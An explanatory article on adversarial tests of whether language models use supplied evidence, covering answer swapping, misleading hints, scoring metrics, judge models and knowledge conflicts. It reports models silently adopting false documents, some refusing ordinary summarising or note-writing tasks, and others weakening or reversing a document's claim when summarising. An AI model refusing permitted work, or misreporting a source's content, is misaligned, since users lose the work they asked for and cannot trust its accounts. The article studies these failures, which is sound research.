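# Adversarial tests of whether language models use new evidence

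## Why a correct answer does not show that the evidence was used

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a factual question from stored knowledge or from evidence. Stored knowledge is what the model learned from its training text and can recall without a document. Evidence, which many papers call context, is text that a person or another program places in the prompt (the model's input) along with the question. Both sources can produce the same answer. If someone asks for the capital of Germany and supplies an encyclopedia article on the country, the model may answer "Berlin" with or without using the article. Adversarial tests of evidence use try to tell these cases apart. The tester alters the evidence, its surroundings or the wording of the question, and checks whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

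Whether a model uses the evidence matters most when its training data doesn't contain the answer, as with last week's contract or a hospital's own records. A model that relies on memory in these cases will give an outdated or made-up answer.

### Stored knowledge and retrieved documents

Researchers often call stored knowledge "parametric", because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured it by training Google's T5 models to answer questions without the supporting documents that came with them. They named this task closed-book question answering, after exams that students must take from memory. In open-book question answering, the system can consult documents. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz-league websites, the smallest T5 model (220 million parameters)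 scored 29.1% and the largest (11 billion) scored 50.1%. Further training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5%.

A language model's stored knowledge stops growing when training stops, and it never includes private documents. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search component finds passages that seem relevant to the question in a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds them to the prompt. The model should then answer from those passages.

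Supplying text helps language models with some facts much more than others. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, an early language model, on the same fill-in-the-blank questions with and without accompanying text. On average, BERT got 30.5% right with no text, 42.8% with a paragraph from a search system, and 63.6% with a Wikipedia snippet known to be relevant. For birth dates, the snippet raised the score from 1.4% to 98.1%, so nearly every correct answer must have come from the snippet. For relations that pair one thing with exactly one other, BERT already scored 74.5% with no text and reached 91.1% with the snippet. For these relations, a correct answer given with the snippet is very weak evidence that BERT used it.

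### Why a high score on a fixed question set proves little

Most popular question sets have the same problem as those one-to-one relations, but to a greater degree. Their questions and passages come from public text, mainly Wikipedia, and developers train language models on the same text. Researchers call this overlap "contamination". A model may get a high open-book score by reciting what it learned in training, without using the passage.

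Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data, so its overlap with test questions is hard to measure directly. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training corpus of 97 million web documents is public. It tested two standard question sets, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). For each question, the researchers searched the corpus, looked for the answer string in the top hundred documents, and had another language model check that the surrounding text answered the question. They found answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items.

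The models recalled far more answers when the search had found them in the training data. On questions whose answers it had not found, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 0.8% and 1.5% closed-book on the two sets. On the others, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate closed-book when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. The advantage persisted even when the models were given the original SQuAD passage. One of the largest scored 72.1% on questions whose answers were in its training data and 61.0% on the rest. That gap shrinks to about four points when a language model grades the answers instead of exact string matching, and the unseen questions may be harder. Still, the gap suggests that stored knowledge raised the open-book score.

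In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closed-book check on three commercial models from 2025 that are much larger than nanochat (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each question in their three sets was supposed to require several documents, but the models answered between 31% and 82% correctly with none. Each sample held only 70 to 100 questions, so the individual figures are rough, and the highest come from a multiple-choice set, where guessing helps. Even so, GPT-5 answered half of the questions from HotpotQA, a widely used set, correctly without documents.

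Scores like these can hide real differences between systems. On the original HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 scored between 83.8% and 86.5% with four different retrieval systems. Liu and colleagues then replaced the names in both the questions and the passages with unfamiliar ones, so that memory was of little use, and scores with the same four systems ranged from 29.7% to 47.3%. The loss of memory may not explain the whole drop. Even with exactly the right documents, GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 43.2%, and some of the passages, which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, may have been harder to follow.

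Liu and colleagues expect "benchmark aging", in which developers train new models on old test sets, to make the problem worse over time. Some test sets are affected more than others. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), closed-book accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 92.8% on CounterFact, a set of simple facts, but was generally low on SQuAD and a version of Natural Questions. Testers therefore have to measure recall for the specific questions and models they use. *RECON* (2026), a test of long documents, put all 1,604 candidate questions to three models closed-book and flagged any that at least two models answered correctly.

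Researchers who train their own models can go further and keep the knowledge out of them, which testers of a finished commercial model cannot do. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on anonymised text. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on closed-book SQuAD after ordinary training and 1.9% after anonymised training. When a model trained this way answers an open-book question correctly, the evidence is almost the only possible source of the answer.

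Asking a model to cite its sources does not show whether it used them either. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the Berlin question in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model can recall "Berlin", find a document that agrees, and cite it. The citation is correct even though the document played no part in the answer. To look for this, they had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer (such as "Emperor penguin") into a document that did not support the claim, and ran the question again. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it.

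Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign that the model answers first and looks for support afterwards. But Command R+, the only model they tested, may instead have taken the answer from a good document and then added the citation by loose word matching. In either case, the citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues also propose that, for a citation to be genuine, altering the relevant information in the cited document should either change the answer or make the model reach it another way. Their experiment did not test this condition. Adversarial tests of evidence use apply much the same idea to the answer itself.

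### Adversarial examples, from images to text

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that it stays close to the original but makes the model's output go wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004. The best-known ones involve image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for them:

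$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters, and *J* a measure of how wrong the model's output is. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows whether raising or lowering the pixel's value increases the error. The method keeps only that sign and multiplies it by a very small number *ε*. Adding the result, *η*, to the image changes the label the classifier assigns, though the change to the pixels is too small for a person to see. One network attacked this way misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

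Computing that gradient requires the model's parameters. Attacks that assume full knowledge of the model are called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial model can. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Most tests of evidence use have to be black-box because the companies that sell the strongest models do not release the parameters.

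*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to programs that answer questions about a paragraph, by adding a distracting sentence that leaves the right answer unchanged. Text makes the tester's job harder. An image with slightly shifted pixels still shows the same thing, so a new label is always an error, but changing one word in a passage can change its meaning, so the tester has to work out the right answer again. This also lets the tester make an edit that should change the answer, which is very useful for testing whether a model reads its evidence.

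### The Athens passage

*ReEval* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is an automatic test that uses both sorts of edit. A language model writes the altered passages, and the test requires only text output from the model being tested. The running example is a question about when Athens emerged as the wealthiest Greek city state, paired with a passage that gives the date as the late 6th century BCE. A model that answers "the late 6th century BCE" is correct, but its answer does not show whether it used the passage.

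One altered version changes only the date, to the early 4th century BCE. Yu and colleagues call this answer swapping. The new date is a planted answer, meaning a false answer that the altered passage supports. This version tests whether the model updates its answer when the evidence changes. A model reciting from memory will still give the 6th century. One that gives the early 4th century almost certainly took it from the passage, since it is unlikely to have learned that date anywhere else.

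The other version, which Yu and colleagues call context enriching, keeps the original date and surrounds it with much more text. The generating model summarises related Wikipedia passages and merges the summary with the sentence that contains the answer. The right answer is still the late 6th century BCE, and the test is whether the model can find it in denser material. A model that has memorised the date can give it without finding the sentence, so Yu and colleagues restrict context enriching to questions that the generating model gets wrong when it has no passage.

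The two edits imitate changes to real documents, where someone corrects one fact on a page or adds text to it. An earlier version of the work, *Automatic Hallucination Assessment for Aligned Large Language Models via Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, found that models are likely to fail when the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge and when the information in the prompt is complex. The two edits also correspond to these two situations.

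### A true answer can still fail

A model scores well on the swapped Athens passage by giving a false answer, because the test measures grounding rather than factual correctness. An answer is grounded if it comes from the supplied evidence and the evidence supports it, whether or not the evidence is true.

In one of ReEval's cases, GPT-4 gave a correct answer that the evidence did not support. The question was whether Baga Beach is in North or South Goa. It is in North Goa, but the altered passage places it in South Goa. GPT-4 answered "North Goa". Yu and colleagues list this as an error because it contradicts the passage's only statement about which part of Goa the beach is in. They use the word "hallucination" for answers that the evidence does not support, even if they are true. GPT-4 may have recalled the geography, or it may have been misled by the word "north", since the passage still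 included a sentence that puts Baga at the north end of a stretch of beaches.

GPT-4's answer is correct, but it counts as a failure because the false passage stands in for a new one. Testers want to know what a model will do with a fact that has changed since its training, and the easiest way to get a fact that contradicts the model's memory is to make one up. The substitute is imperfect because a real correction often comes with a date or an explanation. A model that rejects a false claim about a beach given without either might well accept a genuine update. Failure on a swapped passage is therefore good evidence that the model did not follow the text, but weaker evidence that it would mishandle a real update.

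### How ReEval works

ReEval first selects seed cases, which are existing questions with their answers and passages. A generator model (Yu and colleagues call it the pivot model) tries to answer each question with and without its passage, and ReEval keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly with the passage. Next, ReEval alters the evidence. For answer swapping, the generator model proposes a wrong answer of the same type and rewrites the passage to support it. For context enriching, it picks out the supporting sentence and merges it with the new material. Finally, the testers give the target model, the one under test, the original question with the altered passage and compare its reply with the answer that the altered passage supports. The target can be the generator model itself or a different model.

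## What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds when a model handles a case correctly before it is altered and wrongly afterward. Testers disagree about which answers count as wrong. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models a passage in which Joe Biden picks Julian Castro as health secretary in December 2020. Biden actually picked Xavier Becerra, and a model that answers "Becerra" passes their test. Yu and colleagues would count that answer as an error, as they did when GPT-4 correctly placed Baga Beach in North Goa instead of following the altered passage.

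### Should the passage win?

ReEval is a grounding test, so a model should answer from the passage and fails if it keeps its old answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues made an early case for this rule in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They replaced names, dates and numbers in passages, so that in one of them the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in World War I, a model should answer "Taiwan". They argue that if a system finds documents and then answers from memory, its answers are hard to interpret because they may not match the documents. The system will also get new facts wrong and, as Yu and colleagues add, private ones. The rule therefore suits documents that settle the question, such as a company's current price list or a patient's latest test results, where the model's memory has nothing useful to add.

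Still, a model can fail a grounding test without disobeying its instructions. ReEval's basic prompt describes the passage as one that "provides background knowledge" but doesn't tell the model which source to prefer, so GPT-4 arguably followed the prompt when it answered "North Goa". Longpre and colleagues make an exception for absurd passages, such as one of theirs in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. They accept that a model may have good reason to doubt such a text.

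FutureBench is a resistance test, in which a model fails if it accepts the claim in a false passage. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) argue for this rule by citing Google's AI search summaries, which recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. Better filtering would help, but they expect some bad pages to get through, so the model has to weigh retrieved text against what it learned in training. The rule suits text from the open web, which anyone can publish without vetting.

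Resistance tests assume that the model's memory is more accurate than the passage. A tester can ensure this by choosing questions that the model answers correctly on its own, but the users of a deployed model can't. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) notes that models are reliable on well-known people and places and unreliable on obscure ones, and argues against deciding in advance which source a model should follow. Some of its evidence concerns AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model's answer towards the passage. The push is stronger when the passage and the model's memory diverge more, but the size of the divergence doesn't show which of them is wrong. On questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, wrong passages led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

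The right rule also depends on what the user asks. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a request to summarise a document's claims with the question "should I drink bleach?" A user who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, even if it is false, but one who asks about bleach needs a true answer regardless of the document.

Neither rule is right for every use, so a failure rate means little until the tester has stated which source the model should follow, preferably in the prompt. Lai and Huang do this in their main prompt, where they tell the model that the passage may be incorrect and that, in a conflict, it should give the answer it believes. But they also count how often models adopt the false answer under prompts that give the passage priority, and a model that does so is following instructions.

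### Why a test needs both true and false passages

A model can get a perfect score by ignoring every passage if all the passages are false and only true answers count as correct, or by copying every passage if the passage's answer always counts as correct. Neither habit is useful to someone whose documents are mostly right but sometimes wrong.

Wu and colleagues therefore use true documents as well as altered ones and define three measures. Here "memory" means the answer that the model gives without a document:

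$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\text{answer right} \mid \text{document right or memory right}]$$

$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{document right, memory wrong}]$$

$$\text{context bias} = \Pr[\text{answer wrong} \mid \text{document wrong, memory right}]$$

A model that ignores documents has a context bias near zero and a prior bias near one, while a model that copies documents has the reverse. Only a model that can tell good documents from bad ones has low values on both.

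Training can produce the blanket distrust that these measures are meant to catch. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added text, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. The hints resembled sources such as search results, forum replies and answer keys. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to prefer correct responses over misled ones, using only examples with misleading hints. Its accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. The trained model scored 70.9% with no hint, so correct hints now lowered its accuracy. A test with only misleading hints would have shown only the improvement. The same training did much less damage to another small model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy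 with correct hints fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

Some tests add passages that don't contain the answer. Lai and Huang write three passages for each question, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one leaving the question open. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of passages that differ only in whether they contain the key information. The model should answer from the complete passage and abstain when given the other. This penalises a model that always answers or always abstains.

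### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

After a swap, the model may give the planted answer, the old answer that the original passage supported, or a wrong answer that matches neither, or it may abstain. Lai and Huang sort replies into these four classes, whereas Longpre and colleagues have no class for abstention and put every reply that gives neither the old nor the planted answer under "other".

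The usual summary is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{cases right before and wrong after}}{\text{cases right before}}$$

An attack's success rate depends heavily on which answers count as "wrong". Suppose that a model answers 80 cases correctly with the original passages. After the passages are swapped, it gives the planted answer in 60 cases, repeats the old answer in 8, makes another error in 4 and abstains in 8.

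| Outcome after the swap | Cases | Passage should win | Passage should win, abstaining allowed | Adopting the false claim is the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | 60 | pass | pass | fail |
| Old answer | 8 | fail | fail | pass |
| Other error | 4 | fail | fail | not counted |
| Abstention | 8 | fail | pass | pass |
| **Failure rate** | | **20/80 = 25%** | **12/80 = 15%** | **60/80 = 75%** |

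Every column scores the same replies. Counting every reply that doesn't give the true answer as a successful attack would produce a still higher figure, 90% (72 of 80). Sun and colleagues score misleading hints this strictly, counting how often a hint turns a correct answer into any incorrect one. By their measure, GPT-5.5 fails in 10.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 12.0% and its predecessor Opus 4.7 in 24.6%. The two Claude models are almost equally accurate without hints (96.0% and 96.5%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

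Whether to count an abstention as a successful attack is partly a matter of taste. A swapped passage states the planted answer plainly, so a model that is supposed to answer from it has no good reason to decline. Longpre and colleagues object that abstaining only replaces wrong answers with missing ones, while the model still ignores its evidence. But an abstention can be better for a user than an old answer, because it prompts them to open the document, while the old answer looks as if it came from there. Testers should at least report abstentions separately, so that readers can decide how to count them.

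Studies also differ on what it means for a model to be right before the attack. Yu and colleagues, like Longpre and colleagues, mean that it answered correctly with the original passage, while Sun and colleagues mean that it answered correctly with no added text. A model that answered correctly with the original passage may never have learned the fact in training, in which case the swap creates no knowledge conflict. Rates from the two kinds of study therefore aren't directly comparable.

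**Normalised accuracy.** ReEval's version of the attack success rate counts passes instead of failures. It takes the cases that a model answered correctly before the alteration and gives the share that it still answers correctly afterwards. For swapped passages that means the planted answer, so the model in the example scores 60/80, or 75%. (Those 60 replies are also the 75% failure rate in the last column of the table.)

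Yu and colleagues need this correction because they chose seed cases that ChatGPT, their generator model, had answered correctly, and the other models had failed some of them. On the swapped Natural Questions cases, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, scored 56.7% and GPT-4 scored 81.3%. The normalised scores are 71.7% and 84.7%. About half of the original gap therefore came from cases that the models, mostly Alpaca, had failed before anyone altered the passage. The drawback of the correction is that each model is now scored on its own set of questions, and Alpaca's set is probably easier.

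**Memorisation ratio.** Longpre and colleagues use a measure that compares only the old and planted answers:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the old answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the planted (or "substitute") one. In the example the ratio is 8/68, or about 12%. The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the 12 replies that gave neither answer. A model that gave one old answer, seven planted answers and 72 other errors would have nearly the same ratio (1/8) but would be close to useless. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by plotting the other answers next to the ratio.

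**Paired change.** To compare two prompts on the same *N* cases, Lai and Huang count the cases in which the model adopts the false answer only under the new prompt (*b*) and those in which it does so only under the old one (*c*):

$$\Delta = \frac{100\,(b - c)}{N}$$

The result is the change in adoption, Δ, in percentage points. The number of cases that moved in each direction is also worth reporting, because a prompt that moves fifty cases each way is harmful even though its Δ is zero.

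**Persuasion score.** All of these rates look only at the answer that the model finally gives. A passage can shift the model's probabilities without changing that answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the shift directly:

$$\psi = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c, q)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The term *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of an answer given the question alone, and *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is its probability when the passage *c* precedes the question. If the passage doesn't change these probabilities, the score is zero. Suppose a model gives "late 6th century BCE" a probability of 90% and "early 4th century BCE" 10% without a passage, but 60% and 40% with the swapped Athens passage. "Late 6th century BCE" is still the more likely answer, so the memorisation ratio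 would show complete resistance. But the persuasion score is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Averaging the score over many passages gives the question's "susceptibility score", which measures how much text in general can shift the model's answer probabilities for that question.

The persuasion score has three drawbacks as a measure of success. It records how far a passage shifts the model's answer probabilities but not in which direction, and it requires those probabilities, which a tester who sees only text doesn't have. It also tracks changes in the model's actual answers only loosely. Du and colleagues checked, for 122 topics, whether passages that changed a model's answer to the one they gave had higher scores than passages that left it unchanged. The difference was statistically significant for 59% of topics when the questions were open and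 34% when they were yes-or-no.

### Deciding whether a reply matches an answer

Each of these rates except the persuasion score depends on someone, or some program, deciding which answer a reply contains. The oldest method is exact match, which requires the reply and the reference answer to be the same string after minor clean-up. It is cheap and repeatable, but a model that answers in a full sentence fails. Token overlap, usually called F1, gives partial credit:

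$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. This scoring works poorly for swapped passages because the old answer often resembles the planted one. "Late 6th century BCE" shares two of its four words with "early 4th century BCE", so a model that ignored the swap would still get half credit.

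An entailment check uses a second, smaller model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Yu and colleagues pair the question with the reply and, separately, with the reference answer. They then use the model to check whether the pair containing the reference answer follows from the pair containing the reply. Based on manual inspection, they describe the model as mostly reliable.

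The scoring method greatly affects the results. GPT-4's replies to the swapped Natural Questions cases score 54% by exact match, 69% by token overlap and 81% by entailment. The method can also reverse a ranking. Google's PaLM scores higher than GPT-4 by exact match (57.5% against 54.1%) but lower by entailment (74.7% against 81.3%). For Claude 2, adding five worked examples to the prompt cut the exact-match score from 44.6% to 20.3% but raised the entailment score from 59.1% to 69.8%. The examples apparently changed how Claude 2 worded its answers, and a tester who used only exact match would have concluded that they made it ignore the passage.

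Exact matching also puts some replies in the wrong outcome class. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the replies to swapped passages that it had classed as "other". Eight of them gave the old or the planted answer in different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

Many recent studies use a judge model, which reads the question, the reply and the reference answer and returns a grade. Judges handle varied wording well, but they can misgrade replies to swapped passages, because the reference answer is false. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and asked judge models to grade against them. The judges became much less reliable because they relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference, and the usual changes to the prompt did not fix this. Such a judge might mark "early 4th century BCE" wrong even though the tester planted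 that answer. The judge would then be making the same error that the test looks for in the target model, and it would be wrongly recorded as the target model's error.

A poor judge can also exaggerate an effect when the task is to write text from data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write text from true and false facts, and expected the false ones to cause many more errors. False facts lowered the score by only 0.05 on a five-point scale when the judge was Kimi K3, which agreed well with human graders. They found that a less suitable judge would have made the effect look stronger.

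Lai and Huang give their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, both the true and the planted answer and ask which one the reply matches, so the judge doesn't have to accept a falsehood as correct. They had GPT-5.1 grade 200 of the same replies, 50 from each of four classes. The two judges agreed on all of the true answers, 98% of the abstentions, 90% of the planted answers and 80% of the other errors, or 92% overall. In a larger check of 6,314 replies they agreed on 99.4%, but about 95% of those replies gave the planted answer, which left less room for disagreement. No person graded either set, so the agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges made.

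Reference answers can also cause grading errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against references wrongly accepted only 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match is therefore fairly safe evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong, so failure rates based on mismatches will tend to be too high.

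Sun and colleagues avoid judges in their main results by using only questions answered with an option letter, a number, or yes or no, which a simple program can check. This makes the grading reliable but excludes most of the questions people ask about documents.

### Adopting a claim without flagging it

A model given a suspicious passage could report the passage's claim and then give its own, different answer. This would serve readers who need the document's contents as well as those who need the truth. Most short-answer tests don't allow such a response. ReEval instructs the model to give only the answer, and Lai and Huang forbid explanations in their prompts.

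Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested whether models disclose a conflict when they have room to. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study began with 150 difficult multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics. A language model judged that 142 of them had a wrong option that could support a believable document, and picked the most believable such option for each. Luo and colleagues then kept the 86 questions that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, which showed that the models knew the facts the documents would contradict.

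Another model wrote a document supporting each wrong option, without being told that the option was wrong. In one question, a man has a stab wound to the chest, and his doctors should drain fluid from around the heart. The false documents recommend draining the chest cavity instead. Each document came in three styles: a LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper.

In a multiple-choice experiment, the models read an encyclopaedia-style article, chose an option and justified the choice in two to four sentences. Luo and colleagues also included questions from two older test sets. Every prompt contained a conflict, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked whether each justification pointed it out. Only about a third did. In most of the sets, the models chose the false option more than half the time. They were misled most often on the psychology questions, where they also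 pointed out the conflict least often.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In silent adoption, the more common kind, the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and Qwen did this most often. The prompt did not tell the models which source to prefer, so a tester who wants them to follow the document could defend either answer. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend, because the reader then has no reason to check.

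Silent adoption can occur even when the model has detected the conflict. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged it considerably more often in their reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its reply, than in the justification, while Claude did the reverse. Chat products often hide these traces. Lai and Huang saw something similar in an older model, o4-mini. They took 31 cases in which it had dropped a correct answer for a false one, and asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer in 27 of them, and its replies did not flag a conflict.

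A second experiment used more realistic requests, such as working the document into personal study notes or an emergency department's treatment protocol. All five models also rated the false documents for plausibility from 0 to 3. The share of replies that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible, and it fell in every model. The share that did the task as asked rose from about 80% to nearly all, though almost all of that rise came from Claude Sonnet 5.

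This pattern is worrying because readers are also least likely to notice the most plausible errors. But the plausibility ratings came from the models under test, not from doctors or economists. A low rating and a flag may both mean that the model recognised the claim as false, in which case they are linked partly because they measure the same thing. The flags are also imperfect, since models sometimes flagged a conflict over documents written from the correct answer, perhaps because the generated text contained other mistakes.

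The models also handled bad documents differently. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the task, while GPT-5.4 tended to do it and correct the claim. Which model scored better would therefore depend on whether a test counted refusals or corrections. Of 74 refusals that Luo and colleagues read, only 9 offered nothing beyond the refusal.

### Changing the source's claim

Zahraei and colleagues looked at the reverse problem, in which a model asked to report a document changes the claim to fit its own beliefs. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair have the same wording and structure, and each presents its claim as the finding of a large study. In one the claim agrees with what models generally believe, and in the other it conflicts. The models had to summarise each document, so the passage should win by the terms of the task. The score is the difference between two rates:

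$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate(confirming)} - \text{FaithRate(opposing)}$$

FaithRate is the share of summaries that a judge model considers faithful. A faithful summary reports the document's claim unchanged. It may add a clearly separate disclaimer, so a model can disagree openly without lowering its score. A summary fails if it weakens the claim, inserts a word such as "debunked", corrects the document partway through, treats the document as fiction, or reports the opposite of what the document claims. A refusal also counts as a failure.

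All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to 66.7% of the opposing documents. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap was close to zero on political and moral questions, where models have no settled belief.

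Zahraei and colleagues describe the changes as silent, which was true for some models. On documents about health, science and social bias, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3% of cases and refused to summarise in 46.6%. A refusal may be unhelpful, but the user can see it. The FaithGap does not distinguish between the two, so it needs an accompanying breakdown by type of failure.

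They trace the problem to the training after a model's initial learning from text, especially the stage that teaches it to prefer some responses over others. In the large Tulu 3 model, this stage widened the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Safety examples explain only part of the problem. When they repeated the training without those examples on a smaller model, faithfulness on the safety-related documents improved by 7.5 points, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2.

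Outright reversals may also be rarer with ordinary text. When seven models summarized 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, they changed the claim in 37% to 46% of their direct summaries, mostly by hedging it. Across 4,592 responses, including some in which the models reasoned first, only two reversed a claim without indicating the change.

Telling a model to stick to the document can make it less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues tested a prompt that forbade models to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. It helped most models, but Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points. Much of that model's earlier success had come from reporting the claim and adding a separate disclaimer, and the new prompt did not allow disclaimers.

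## Choosing questions by what the model already knows

The same altered passage can test different things in different models. An altered passage about when Athens became the wealthiest Greek city state conflicts with a model's memory only if the model has memorised the date. Otherwise, it mainly tests reading comprehension. Testers therefore check which questions a model can already answer before they alter any passages, and choose their questions accordingly.

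### Asking each question twice

In ReEval, the generator model answers each question closed-book and then open-book, with the original passage. ReEval then sorts the questions into four groups based on the two results.

| Closed-book | Open-book | What a swapped case can show | What an enriched case can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Whether the model follows the passage when its memory disagrees | Little, because the model may recall the answer without reading |
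| Wrong | Right | Whether the model reads the new answer, with no correct memory in the way | Whether the model can still find the answer in denser text |
| Right | Wrong | Little, because the model already failed with the original passage | Little, for the same reason |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little, because the question, passage or reference answer may be at fault | Little, for the same reason |

Yu and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly open-book. If the model already failed before the alteration, a failure afterward could have the same cause, such as a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Questions that a model gets right closed-book but wrong open-book are worth examining, because the original passage seems to have misled the model, though the tester's edit can't have caused that error.

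For context enriching, they also drop questions the model answers correctly closed-book, since it could pass those from memory. Answer swapping doesn't need this rule because a model that gives the old answer fails.

The selection removes a large share of the questions. After discarding duplicates, very short passages and answers of more than five words, Yu and colleagues had 7,189 items from Natural Questions, which yielded 3,539 swapped cases and 2,211 enriched ones. Another 1,380 items from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions dated June 2022 to November 2023, yielded 1,000 swapped and 814 enriched cases.

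These counts also roughly indicate how many swapped cases contradict something the generator model could recall. If both kinds of case came from the same seeds and the rewriting lost none, ChatGPT had correctly answered only about 1,330 of the 3,539 swapped Natural Questions cases closed-book (38%), and 186 of the 1,000 from RealtimeQA. For ChatGPT, then, most of the swapped cases tested reading more than willingness to accept evidence that contradicts a correct memory.

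A wrong closed-book answer doesn't rule out a conflict, though, because the model may firmly believe something false. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates such beliefs from ignorance. It collects 100 answers to each question across 20 paraphrases and runs a series of statistical tests on them. The model's knowledge counts as absent if most answers are refusals or fall outside the possible options, or if the answers are spread evenly, as in random guessing. Otherwise the tests check whether one answer clearly leads or several are tied, and whether the correct answer is among them. If a model consistently gives the same wrong date for Athens, the swapped passage would contradict a belief, but the four-cell probe would group that model with those that have no belief about the date.

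### What selection does to the scores

The generator model starts at 100% by construction, while other target models start lower. Normalised accuracy corrects for this and can change the models' order. On the enriched Natural Questions cases, Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4 has a higher raw score than PaLM (68.4% against 66.8%) but lower normalised accuracy (73.6% against 75.7%). Both gaps are small, so it is safest to assume that the test doesn't separate the two models.

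The generator model's perfect starting score is also somewhat inflated. Some of its correct answers will have been lucky, and it would probably miss a few if tested again on the same unaltered passages. Part of the drop from 100% would then be due to chance rather than the attack. Testers can measure this part by running the original cases again and using the new score as the baseline.

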